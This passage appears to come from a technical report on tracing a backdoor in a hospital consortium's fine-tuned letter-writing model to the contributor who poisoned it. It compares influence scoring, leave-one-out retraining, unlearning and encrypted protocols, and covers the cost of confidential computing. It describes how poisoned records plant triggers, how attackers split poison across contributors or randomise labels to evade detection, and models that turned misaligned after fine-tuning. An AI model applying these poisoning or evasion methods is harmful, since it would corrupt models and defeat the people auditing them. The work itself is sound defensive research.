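The best check on an influence score is to retrain the model on different data and see what changes. Li and colleagues did this with GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, and 232,585 passages from Wikipedia. They drew 100 random halves of the data and trained five models from scratch on each half. For each of 487 test passages, they added up the scores of the training passages in each half and used the total to predict how well the models trained on that half would do on that test passage. They measured the rank correlation between prediction and result, which is 1 if the predictions put the 100 halves in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

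| Method | What it compares | Average correlation with retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Full gradients, corrected for curvature | 0.39 |
| LoRIF | Projected low-rank gradients, corrected for curvature | 0.14 to 0.34, depending on the index |
| LoGRA | Projected gradients, corrected for curvature | 0.14 to 0.31, depending on the index |
| Plain dot product | Projected gradients, no correction | 0.06 |
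| Representation similarity | The model's final internal states | 0.01 |

The result for representation similarity casts doubt on fingerprint searches such as CalTrain's. Comparing internal states can find passages that resemble a query, but in this test the resemblance predicted almost nothing about what retraining would do. The test used ordinary text, however, and a fingerprint might still work for a strong backdoor.

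Li and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing a single record. They chose 50 of 1,024 training passages at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 more that each left out a different chosen passage, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The average correlation with the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

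Li and colleagues averaged both the measured effects and the scores over 50 models. The averaging matters because one record has a tiny effect. In a pool of a million, a record with a score of 2 would change the query's loss by two millionths, and the random order of training could easily change the loss by more than that. The hospitals have one model from one training run, so their scores for individual records would probably be less reliable.

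The highest LoRIF scores were more informative than the overall correlations suggest. For each of ten test passages, Li and colleagues removed the 128 highest-scoring training passages and retrained. This raised the models' perplexity on the test passage by 0.87 on average, whereas removing the 128 lowest-scoring passages lowered it by 0.07. The removed groups were similar in size to a set of 250 poisoned records, although nobody had planted any records in these data.

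Retraining large models hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the team used a test that needs less. They took the highest-scoring records for a query, trained the model on them for one more step, and measured how much more probable its original response became. On OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning records, LoRIF's best setting scored 0.99%, LoGRA 0.55% and representation similarity 0.14%. On Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million records, LoRIF scored 0.39% and LoGRA 0.18%. These results show that training on the selected records can make a response more probable, but not that the model learned the response from them.

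The OLMo-3-7B results include an example of what text matching would miss. One fine-tuning record contained a request for a hateful monologue, framed as fiction, and an answer that added a disclaimer and then complied. LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked this record first for many queries on other sensitive subjects, such as verbal abuse and a negligence case, while representation similarity did not retrieve it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a pattern of disclaiming and then complying, which is possible, but a record with an unusually large gradient can also rank highly for many unrelated queries. The hospitals could check for this by scoring the same record against letters that have no fault.

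### What a correlation of 0.4 means for an accusation

If the scores and the true effects both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.4 means that when the investigator picks two records at random, the one with the higher score had the larger true effect about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That advantage can be useful over thousands of records, but it would be poor evidence against the hospital that supplied any one of them.

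The highest scores also need interpretation. Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether the top-ranked record was relevant to each of 1,000 queries. It rated LoRIF's top-ranked record completely irrelevant for 18% of queries on the 7-billion-parameter model and 16% on the 70-billion-parameter one. Some of those records may have had a real effect that their text doesn't show, while others may have been ranked first by mistake. A hospital accused because of such a ranking could fairly ask how the investigator knows the difference.

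These correlations describe ordinary records, most of which have little effect on any particular query. In practice, the standard formula can completely miss poisoned records, even though they should be easier to find because they act together and strongly affect the faulty letter.

### Why poison can score low

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a deliberately easy test of influence estimation. An image classifier was trained on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. It classified every new zero as an aeroplane. A classifier trained without the added images did so about half the time, so the 150 zeros were plainly responsible. Yet the standard influence formula ranked frogs as the training images that most influenced the classification of a new zero.

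Poisoned records get low influence scores because their gradients are small. A model learns a simple, repeated pattern quickly, and by the end of training its loss on these records is close to zero. A record with almost no loss has almost no gradient. The poisoned records also keep one another's loss low, since each one trains the model on the same pattern.

In the two-weight example, suppose record P is poisoned and pushes in the same direction as record B, but the model has learned it so well that its gradient is only (0, 0.02). Its influence score is 0.02, far below record A's 0.6. To correct this, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Record P's gradient becomes (0, 1), which scores 1, and record A's becomes (1, 0), which scores 0.2. The poisoned record now ranks above record A.

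Their main method, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), applies this correction at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It compares the directions of the training and query gradients at each checkpoint and adds up the results. Early checkpoints help because they are saved before the model has fully learned the poisoned records. GAS does not use the Hessian.

The researchers tested GAS on four published attacks on image, speech and text models. The text attack targeted a sentiment classifier with 125 million parameters and hid 50 poisoned film reviews among 67,349 clean ones, or about one in 1,350. GAS and a variant that corrects each layer separately identified the poisoned reviews almost perfectly, while the standard influence formula did poorly. The hospitals' ratio of one in 4,000 is harder, and their model writes whole letters instead of choosing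 between two labels.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also found that influence scores can help tell whether a query was the target of an attack. When it was, the poisoned records formed a separate group with scores far above the rest. For ordinary queries, the scores tailed off without such a group. An investigator who sees no separate group has grounds to report that no poisoned records were found, which a search for the nearest records can't provide by itself.

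The hospitals would have to prepare for GAS before training, because the enclave must save sealed checkpoints as training proceeds. It must then compute every record's gradient at each checkpoint, or at least at several. *dattri-LLM* can capture gradients during an ordinary training run, while the program already has the records open. That would save work, but each record's gradient would be captured when its batch came up. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that two identical records can then get very different scores.

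LoRIF's index uses only the finished model, and its formula does not correct for gradient length. A program could make that correction from the stored columns and rows without opening any records. It is uncertain whether the correction would be enough without the earlier checkpoints.

### Honest contributors with unusual data

Poison Forensics, also from 2022, starts from a misclassified input, then repeatedly groups the training records and discards the clean groups until the poisoned records remain, according to *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024).

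Jia and colleagues adapted both GAS and Poison Forensics to federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share only the changes to the model. Most tests had 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. Both methods had access to everyone's raw data, much as a program in an enclave would. On a standard set of small photographs, each method wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest participants as malicious in two of the three attacks. On tweets, Poison Forensics flagged between 1% and 28% of the honest participants, depending on the attack, and the adapted GAS flagged between 1% and 8%. GAS did worst on handwritten digits, where in one attack it flagged 41% of the honest participants and missed 95% of the malicious ones. GAS doesn't itself classify participants as malicious, so part of this error may come from the clustering step that Jia and colleagues added.

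Honest participants can be falsely accused when their data push the model towards the answer the attacker wants. If that answer is "cat", for example, participants with many cat pictures also push the model towards it. Jia and colleagues therefore use a second query with the same label but no trigger. Honest participants with many cat pictures score highly on both queries, while malicious ones score highly only on the query with the trigger. In the main tests, their method accused at most 4% of honest participants. It scores each participant's changes to the model, so it would need adapting to score records pooled in an enclave.

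A hospital that treats mostly young, healthy patients might supply thousands of letters that rightly contain no interaction warning, and all of them could score highly against the faulty letter. For the second query, the investigator could pair the same letter with the same patient's notes, leaving out the odd phrase. Hospital 7's poisoned records should score much lower on this query, while the innocent hospital's records should score about the same.

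### Tracing harm to harmless-looking records

Reddy and colleagues (October 2026) tested gradient tracing on records that are unlikely to make a reader suspicious. They used models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, the model may give advice about robbing banks even though the fine-tuning data contain none.

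Their method, SimpleLoRIF, stores one column and one row for each layer, which LoRIF can also do, but it omits the curvature correction and uses only the model's last four blocks. It processed 939,343 records, close to the size of the hospitals' pool, in about an hour on eight GPUs. The team collected harmful answers from two models fine-tuned on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average similarity to those answers. A random insecure program outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model.

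Even at the better figure, with a clean record outscoring a poisoned one 13.5% of the time, the average poisoned record in the hospitals' pool would have about 135,000 clean records above it. At Qwen's rate, it would have nearly 400,000. Nobody could inspect a list that long, though a slight excess of high scores from one hospital might still show up in that hospital's total.

Leaving out the curvature correction may also make the scores less accurate. Without it, the rank correlation in Li and colleagues' main test fell from 0.31 to 0.06, although Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need the correction because they only rank the records. The drop was much smaller in the one-step test on OLMo-3-7B, from 0.55% to 0.41%. The hospitals' program could calculate the scores both ways, and a large disagreement would be a reason for caution.

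The best evidence that such scores pick out causes comes from changing the data and retraining. Reddy and colleagues scored a large public fine-tuning dataset against unsafe answers and removed the 20% of records that matched most closely. Models trained on the remaining records were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that searches for text to defeat a model's safeguards. Having a language model choose which records to remove worked less well. Reddy and colleagues also cite work by He and colleagues in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking records chosen by gradient raised an attack's success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random records.

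Removing a fifth of a dataset is reasonable for a developer who wants a safer model, but it would be an imprecise way to find 250 records in a million and would reveal little about who supplied them. Reddy and colleagues also found that gradients from one model do not always work for attributing another model's answers, so the hospitals should build their index from the model that developed the fault.

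### Scoring encrypted gradients without an enclave

Yang and colleagues show that the parties can calculate influence scores without trusted hardware. Their Trustworthy Influence Protocol uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. They designed it for a buyer who wants to know whether a seller's data would improve a model before paying for them. In the hospital case, the investigator would take the buyer's place and each hospital would be a seller:

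1. The investigator computes the query's gradient, multiplies it by the inverse curvature, encrypts the result with a public key and sends it to a broker. Only the investigator has the matching secret key.
2. Each hospital computes a shortened gradient for each of its records, encrypts it with the investigator's public key and sends it to the broker.
3. The broker multiplies the encrypted lists and adds up the products, which gives an encrypted score for each record. It can't read the gradients or the scores.
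4. The investigator decrypts the scores.

Encryption did little harm to the scores. Their correlation with unencrypted scores was 1.00 for a small image network, 0.97 for the language model BERT and 1.00 for GPT-2, though the GPT-2 test covered only about 21 records, with 384 numbers for each. These correlations show that the encrypted arithmetic works, but they don't measure how well the scores predict the data's effect on the model.

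A second experiment did test prediction. Yang and colleagues took 1.29 million discharge records from 54 Maryland hospitals and simulated 50 markets. In each market, a hospital scored bundles of 2,000 records from other hospitals, and the researchers measured how much each bundle improved the hospital's model for predicting readmissions. The scores and the improvements had an average correlation of 0.96. This is not comparable to LoRIF's 0.34, because the model was a small classifier, the bundles were large, and only the last part of the model was retrained, for a single pass through the data. The researchers also ignored the sign of each correlation when averaging, and each market had fewer than eight bundles on average. Random scores reached 0.35 on the same measure.

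Encryption added about 0.15 seconds per record in all three tests of the arithmetic. At that rate, it would add about 42 hours for the hospitals' million records on one machine. Several machines could share the work, but a larger model would probably need longer gradients and more time.

The protocol assumes that everyone follows its steps, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. This assumption suits a market better than an investigation, because a hospital that planted poisoned records could compute its gradients from harmless ones, or send zeros, and the broker could not tell. An enclave prevents this because the approved program computes the gradients from records that each hospital committed to before training.

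| | Gradient index in an enclave | Trustworthy Influence Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the records hidden | The parties trust the chip's protections, its manufacturer and the approved code | The parties trust the encryption, and trust the broker not to pass gradients to the investigator |
| Using the right gradients | Attested code computes them from the committed records | The parties trust each hospital to compute its own |
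| Keeping the model secret | The weights can stay inside the enclave | Every hospital needs the weights |
| Calculating the scores correctly | Attestation identifies the program that ran | The parties trust the broker to do the arithmetic |

The hospitals encrypt their gradients with the investigator's key, so if the broker passed the gradients on, the investigator could decrypt all of them as well as the scores. The hospitals would therefore need a broker with no ties to the investigator.

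Each hospital could instead compute its gradients in its own enclave, which would attest to the program and the records before encrypting the results. The broker could then reject gradients from any other source, but the hospitals would be trusting the hardware again. The cryptography would still let them avoid pooling their gradients on one machine, though scoring would be much slower.

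## Can the model be retrained without a suspect's data?

Influence scores approximate the effect of retraining without a record, as Li and colleagues note. A program in the enclave can also retrain the model without one hospital's data and check whether the fault is still there. This method, called leave-one-contributor-out retraining, requires no assumptions about gradients or the shape of the loss. But each test takes about as much computation as the original fine-tuning, and protected hardware slows it further.

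### A retraining test in the enclave

The hospitals would approve the retraining program before training begins, together with a set of test cases. These could be notes for 200 invented patients who all need a drug-interaction warning. Once the doctor has found the odd phrase, a test would run as follows:

1. The investigator submits the phrase and names the hospital to leave out.
2. The program unseals the other nine hospitals' records in protected memory and checks them against the commitments made before training.
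3. It starts from the same general-purpose model and repeats the fine-tuning with the same code, settings and random seeds. (A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the records.)
4. It has the new model write letters from the 200 notes, with and without the phrase, and counts the missing warnings.
5. It releases the backdoor's success rate, meaning the share of letters with no warning when the phrase is present, and the same figure without the phrase for comparison. It then erases the new model.

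The investigator also needs to test the general-purpose model as a control. If it already omits warnings when the phrase appears, the fault predates the fine-tuning and no hospital caused it. The program should also repeat the training with all ten hospitals' data. If the fault doesn't return, its absence from a run without the suspect's data proves little.

Removing 100,000 records can also change a model in ways unrelated to poison, so the program should compare each result with a run that leaves out 100,000 random records. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained a 152-million-parameter model on web text and four kinds of arithmetic example, and tested it on 200 new problems. They continued training from a point where it could solve 17 of them, leaving out one kind of data in each run, and repeated each run with three seeds.

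| Data left out | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Simple arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |

The result for worked examples is clearly different from the control, while the results for code and for procedures in words are close to it. The team also trained a model without web text, and it solved 15 more problems than the control. Leaving out web text raised arithmetic's share of the training data from 50% to 57%, which could explain the gain. The hospitals could see a similar effect. If Hospital 3 supplied many of the letters with proper warnings, removing its data would make warnings rarer and might make the fault worse.

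### Counting the runs

Removing each of the ten hospitals in turn takes ten runs, which can all happen at the same time on separate machines. Repeated halving takes only three or four runs, but each has to wait for the result of the one before. The program first leaves out Hospitals 1 to 5. If the fault disappears, the culprit is one of those five, and otherwise it is one of the other five. The program then splits the remaining suspects in the same way until one hospital is left.

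Halving works only if there is one culprit and every test is reliable. If each test gave the right answer 90% of the time, four in a row would be right only 66% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result would raise this to 89%, but would take up to twelve runs.

An investigator who already has a suspect needs far fewer tests. If a phrase search has found 250 suspicious records from Hospital 7, the program can remove only those records and retrain the model. The result is stronger evidence than retraining without any of the hospital's data, because 99.975% of the training data stay the same. If the fault disappears, those records were necessary for it. Retraining is much less useful for finding the records, because the other 249 can still create the backdoor when any one is removed.

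### Random differences between runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models if their random seeds differ. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore splits the error in any prediction about retraining into a part that a better method could reduce and a part due to randomness, which no method could predict from the data. It removes the random part by fixing every random choice, including the starting weights and the order of the records.

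To retrain without a suspect's records, the program should keep the original order and skip those records. Reusing the seed alone doesn't preserve the order, because shuffling 900,000 records with a seed first used for a million produces an unrelated order. Ilyas and Engstrom do the equivalent of skipping by giving every record a weight and setting the weight of a removed record to zero.

Retraining with the original random seed estimates what this particular model would have done without Hospital 7's data, while retraining with new seeds shows what training without those data usually does. The hospitals should want both, because an accusation is weak if removing the data eliminates the backdoor under one order of the records but not under others.

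Measurements so far suggest that a strong backdoor is fairly stable across training runs. Souly and colleagues trained every combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents with three seeds. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results for different model sizes overlapped throughout training. Scores for individual records are much less stable. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and the correlations between the runs' rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns for whole kinds of data did persist between runs. This is encouraging for a test that removes whole contributors, but it may not apply to ten hospitals' letters, which resemble one another far more than code resembles web text.

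Nobody appears to have measured how much a backdoor's success rate varies when a developer retrains a large language model without one contributor's data. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 10 percentage points. A drop from 90% to 5% would then be obvious from one or two runs. A drop of 10 points would reach two standard errors only with about eight runs without the hospital's data and eight control runs. Testing all ten hospitals against the same controls would take 88 runs, and there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of nine innocent hospitals reached that threshold by luck.

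### When two guilty hospitals both look innocent

More repeats do not help if several contributors supplied the same poison. Suppose Hospitals 2 and 7 each supplied 250 poisoned records, and 250 are enough to plant the backdoor:

| Data left out | Poisoned records remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | Fault present |
| Hospital 2 | 250 | Fault present |
| Hospital 7 | 250 | Fault present |
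| Any other single hospital | 500 | Fault present |
| Hospitals 2 and 7 | 0 | Fault absent |

All ten removal tests give the same result, so no hospital appears responsible. An attacker with access to two hospitals may not need extra poisoned records. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were usually enough. If the fault in the hospitals' model were as easy to plant, the attacker could divide 250 poisoned records evenly between two hospitals, and removing either hospital's data would still leave 125.

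*UTrace* proves a general version of this result. Suppose one model can minimise both the loss on the clean data and the loss on the poisoned data. This is plausible for a backdoor, because clean records do not contain the trigger and so never contradict the poisoned ones. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two losses, so a model that minimises both also minimises the total, whatever the weights. Reducing the share of poison therefore leaves the best models unchanged, as long as some poison remains. The proof assumes that training finds one of these models. Real training can fail to learn from very little poison, as it did with Souly and colleagues' 100 documents, so removing the data of one of two guilty hospitals will sometimes weaken the fault.

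Halving can miss the culprits and also identify a hospital whose data did not cause the fault. In the example above, the program first leaves out Hospitals 1 to 5. The fault persists because of Hospital 7, so the program clears all five, including Hospital 2. It then puts them back and leaves out Hospitals 6 and 7. The fault persists because of Hospital 2, so the program clears those two as well. It leaves out Hospital 8 and then Hospital 9, with the same result each time, and wrongly identifies Hospital 10 as the culprit. A confirming run without Hospital 10 would expose the mistake. The program could also exclude cleared hospitals from later runs. It would then correctly find Hospital 7, and a new search without Hospital 7 would find Hospital 2.

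Another remedy is to train on one hospital's data at a time. Either Hospital 2's or Hospital 7's data alone would plant the backdoor. The ten runs process each hospital's records once, so together they require about as much computation as one full run, while the ten removal runs require as much as nine. Souly and colleagues' results support this test, because the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed between sets of 1,000 and 100,000. The test would miss poison that works only in combination, such as 40 records from each of two hospitals when the backdoor needs 60. Each model also needs to be tested without the trigger, because one trained only on young, healthy patients might always leave out warnings.

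Training on groups of hospitals could catch some of these combinations. Removing every possible pair would take 45 runs, but group testing can use fewer. It works like testing a mixture of several people's blood for an infection, where one negative result clears everyone in the group. *FedGT* (2023) applies group testing to federated learning by assigning participants to overlapping groups and inferring from the pattern of results who is malicious, with some chance of error. The hospitals should train on each group's data alone instead of removing it, because a removal test can clear a group that contains a culprit.

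### Retraining less, or training separately

Restarting from a saved checkpoint avoids repeating the early part of training. However, if the poisoned records are spread evenly, the model has already seen about 125 of them by the halfway point. A model retrained from there without Hospital 7's data could still have the fault, which would wrongly clear the hospital. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, an English-to-German backdoor faded only slowly. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through would reflect only about 25 poisoned records, but using it would save just a tenth of the work.

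The program could instead retrain an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the rest of the model stays fixed, or it could retrain a smaller model. A smaller model is a reasonable stand-in for studying a simple backdoor, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested. It may be a poor stand-in for studying a missing warning if it can't write competent discharge letters. The investigator can check the substitute by training it on all ten hospitals' data. If it doesn't develop the fault, removal tests on it can't show whose data caused the fault. If it does, the tests can narrow the list of suspects before a full retraining run confirms the result.

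Sharded training avoids retraining by training a separate model on each contributor's data. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) proposes this for joint training under secure multi-party computation, with the data divided by owner and the models combined in an ensemble, a group of models that answer together. If the hospitals did this, an investigator could give the faulty case to each of the ten models and see which ones left out the warning. To remove a hospital, they would only have to drop its model. However, the hospitals would lose much of the benefit of pooling, because no model would learn from more than one hospital's patients. They would also have to choose this design before training, then run ten models for every letter and combine their predictions word by word.

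### Camel and approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little further to undo the effect of chosen data. In *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022) describe audits that trace a fault to the party responsible while secure multi-party computation keeps everyone's data private. According to the *UTrace* paper, which calls this system Camel, it makes a copy of the model for each contributor and trains the copy to give every possible label the same probability on that contributor's records. Camel then runs the misclassified input through each copy, and the contributor whose copy shows the largest rise in loss is the main suspect.

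This can work when several contributors hold the same poison, because the extra training lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's label when the trigger is present. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and two contributors hold equal amounts of poison. The original model gives the attacker's label a probability close to 1. After Camel unlearns one guilty contributor, half of the poisoned examples train the model to predict the attacker's label and half train it to give all ten labels equal probability, so the probability of the attacker's label falls to about 0.55. It hardly changes when Camel unlearns an innocent contributor. In *UTrace*'s tests on small photographs with ten data owners, unlearning ranked every guilty owner above every innocent one for a standard backdoor, even with four guilty owners. Poison made up 5% of those data, compared with 0.025% of the hospitals' pool.

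An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. *UTrace* added random labels to the poisoned examples, which made the model unsure about inputs with the trigger, so unlearning those examples changed less. *UTrace* combined this with a backdoor that moved every class to a different one, and the ranking score with one guilty owner fell to 0.32, where 1 is perfect and a random order would average 0.29. The method also flagged too many innocent owners. For the standard backdoor with one guilty owner, the rate was about 2.5% at a threshold meant to give 0.1%. These results come from a paper that proposes a rival system, which compares gradients instead, but the paper's explanation of the weakness is convincing.

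Most of Camel's running time comes from the cryptography. Preparing the copies for the photograph classifier took 696 hours when all parties were assumed to follow the protocol, and 2,734 hours, or nearly four months, with protection against parties that cheat. With that protection, each later investigation took 27 seconds on a local network or 73 minutes over a simulated long-distance connection. An enclave would avoid most of this work because it can use ordinary arithmetic. The hospitals could still prepare one model per contributor in advance, as Camel does, because the same ten models can test any trigger discovered later.

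Unlearning only the most suspicious records would damage the model less than unlearning all of a hospital's records, but it is less reliable. *Delta-Influence* reports that traditional unlearning methods often struggle to remove the influence of poisoned data when investigators can identify only a few of the affected examples.

### Differentiating through a replayed run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom propose, also calculates influence scores, but it obtains them by following the training run backwards instead of approximating the curvature of the loss:

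1. The program replays the run with the same seeds and computes how the query's loss would change if each final weight moved.
2. It goes back one training step and calculates how the final loss would have changed if each record in that batch had counted slightly more.
3. It also calculates how a change in the model's weights before that step would have affected the final loss, and carries the result back to the previous step.
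4. At the start of the run, it adds up each record's contributions from all the steps in which the record appeared.

A single MAGIC replay takes three to five times as long as training the model, which is between a third and just over half the time needed for the ten removal runs. Adding up each hospital's scores would then give predictions for all ten hospitals. When Ilyas and Engstrom left out a random 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97. The older methods they tested did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate when they left out 20% of the data, and removing one hospital would leave out 10%.

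Long training runs cause more serious problems. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to all 30,518 training steps of a model with 86 million parameters, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the numbers prevented this, but the scores' correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. When the scores covered just 100 steps of a larger model's training, the typical correlation was at least 0.86. Fine-tuning on the hospitals' million records in batches of 512 would take about 1,950 steps, which is between these two lengths, so the hospitals would need to check the predictions against a few real retraining runs before relying on them.

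MAGIC cannot solve duplicated poison, because it predicts the effect of removing Hospitals 2 and 7 together by adding their separate effects. In the example, each separate effect is close to zero, so the sum is too, although removing both hospitals' data would eliminate the fault. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the data weights have predictable effects, and many standard training procedures have to be altered to make them smooth.

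Each query normally needs its own replay. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for large sets of queries by using each replay to measure a weighted combination of them. For the hospitals, a simple average would often be enough. The program could average the loss over several faulty letters and run one replay to estimate each hospital's effect on the fault in general.

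### Keeping the data for later

These retraining tests work only if someone keeps the training data or supplies it again. If a guilty hospital withdraws its decryption key, the program can still train without that hospital's data, which is the most important test in that hospital's case. But the program can no longer repeat the original training or test the other hospitals separately, because those runs need the missing data.

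Hospitals that supply their data again can change them. Hospital 7 could leave out the poisoned records, and the repeated run would then show no fault. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues point out in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) that parties may alter the data they supply for an audit, so the audit must tie those data to the original training inputs. The commitments made before training do this, but they require an exact match. A hospital that still has its patients' files might fail the check because it has since corrected a spelling or exported the files in another format. Storing the sealed training records is safer than relying on hospitals to recreate them.

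If the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers the hospitals, they may keep personal data only for a limited time and, with exceptions, must erase a patient's data on request. If a few patients ask for this, the program can skip their records and still run a useful test, provided it keeps the hashes needed to check the rest. If a hospital has to delete its whole share of the data, the original training run can't be repeated.

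The hospitals could prepare for this by training the ten leave-one-out models while they still have the data, then sealing the models for later tests. This would take the compute of about nine extra training runs before anyone had reported a fault. It might not settle the legal problem, because a model can memorise parts of its training data, so nine of the ten stored models could still contain traces of a patient's record after it was erased from the pool.

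## Does the work fit in protected memory, and what does it cost?

All three methods assume that protected hardware can hold a large language model. Early enclaves were too small. The processors that Gu and colleagues used for CalTrain gave enclaves 128 MB of protected memory, while a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, more than 100 times as much. Confidential GPUs now have enough protected memory to fine-tune models of up to about 90 billion weights on one machine, so the main drawback for the hospitals is the added time.

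### From 128 MB to a whole machine

An SGX enclave can work on more data than its protected memory holds by paging. The computer encrypts a block of the enclave's data, moves it to ordinary memory, and brings it back and decrypts it when the program needs it. This works well for programs that use a little of their data at a time. Training uses every weight in every step, so a 14 GB model would have to pass through the 128 MB of protected memory at least twice per step, once to compute the loss and once to compute the gradient. Gu and colleagues warn that paging may slow an enclave significantly, but they give no figure.

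This is why CalTrain kept only the network's first layers inside the enclave. In each training step, the enclave passed its last layer's output to the layers outside, which sent back the error signals needed to update the weights of the layers inside.

The split had to come late enough that the output no longer showed the picture. To find that point, the team turned each layer's output into images and gave them to a second network. This network classified some outputs from the first three layers much as it classified the original picture. After the fourth layer, its classifications were no closer to the original than a uniform guess. The team therefore put four layers in the enclave: three convolutional layers with weights and one that only shrinks the image.

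At that split, an 18-layer network took 8.1% longer to train on 50,000 small images. The slowdown ranged from 6% with two convolutional layers in the enclave to 22% with all ten. Gu and colleagues suspect the slowdown arose because a compiler setting that speeds up arithmetic had no effect inside the enclave, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of paging. The paper lists no GPU for the test server, so the comparison is probably with the same processor outside an enclave. A GPU would have been much faster than either.

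Splitting the model would not protect the hospitals' records, because a language model's internal states can reveal the exact text even in late layers, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed. The whole model therefore has to stay inside protected memory.

Intel later raised the SGX limit to as much as 512 GB per processor on some server chips. That is enough for the model, but a process enclave still computes without a GPU. Confidential virtual machines instead protect whatever memory the operator assigns to them. The virtual machine in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) had 234 GB.

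Confidential virtual machines also give administrators more ways to get in. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system therefore releases decryption keys only to the attested program and stops the operating system from copying out the program's memory. These protections did not measurably slow a language model running in the machine. With the verifier on the same computer, attesting the virtual machine, the GPU and the program took about 1.2 seconds in total, which is negligible compared with hours of training.

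GPU memory now sets the practical limit. The H100 has 80 GB, the H200 has 141 GB, and the newer B200 has 183 GB of usable memory. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights typically takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and the running averages the optimiser keeps. A 7-billion-weight model needs 112 GB and fits on one B200. A 70-billion-weight model needs 1,120 GB. Eight B200s have 1,464 GB in total, which leaves about 340 GB for the intermediate results of each step.

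### Eight GPUs with protection switched on

The most detailed measurements of confidential training come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with a commercial interest in showing low overhead. Their results are easier to trust because they ran each job on the same computer, with the same disks and eight B200s, and changed only whether the GPUs and virtual machine were protected. They also report the cases that went badly.

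| Model | Time per training step, unprotected | Time per training step, protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid put the usual slowdown for training in bf16, a 16-bit number format, at 10% to 13%. The hospitals would have no reason to choose FP8, an 8-bit format, here because it was slower than bf16 even without protection.

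Traffic between GPUs caused nearly all of the slowdown. In the 41-billion-weight runs, the eight GPUs split the work of each layer, so they exchanged partial results at every layer, and confidential mode encrypts those exchanges. Encryption cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 10% to 18%, and a small transfer took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Calculations within each GPU did not slow down. Protection also used 700 MB of memory per GPU, too little to affect the hospitals' plans.

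The connection between the main processor and each GPU slowed down much more. It carried about 10 GB per second, because a single processor core does all the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads did not help. Elsewhere the paper gives 3.5 GB per second for the same kind of transfer, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. It does not explain why the two protected speeds differ. Either speed is fast enough for fine-tuning. The hospitals' million records contain about 2 GB of text, and the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would take about two seconds to load over eight links at the higher speed, or five at the lower. A large gradient index puts much more load on this connection.

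Asad and Grunseid report only one timing for each training configuration and don't report how much timings vary between runs, so a difference of one or two percentage points may be random variation. They did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

### Why other tests found larger slowdowns

Tests on earlier GPUs have mostly measured inference, in which a trained model generates text. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla and its subsidiary Anonym, compared protected and unprotected inference on a single H100. At a fixed rate of requests, the unprotected machine produced 17.7% more tokens per second with a 7-billion-weight model and 21.1% more with a 30-billion-weight one. With a constant number of requests in progress, the gap was 11.5% to 20.2%. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

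Schambach and colleagues, some of whom also work for a confidential-computing company, found a larger effect on an H200. Protection reduced the output of an 8-billion-parameter model by 63% when it handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64 at once. They attribute the loss to the extra copying and encryption between processor and GPU, which matters less when each transfer gives the GPU more work.

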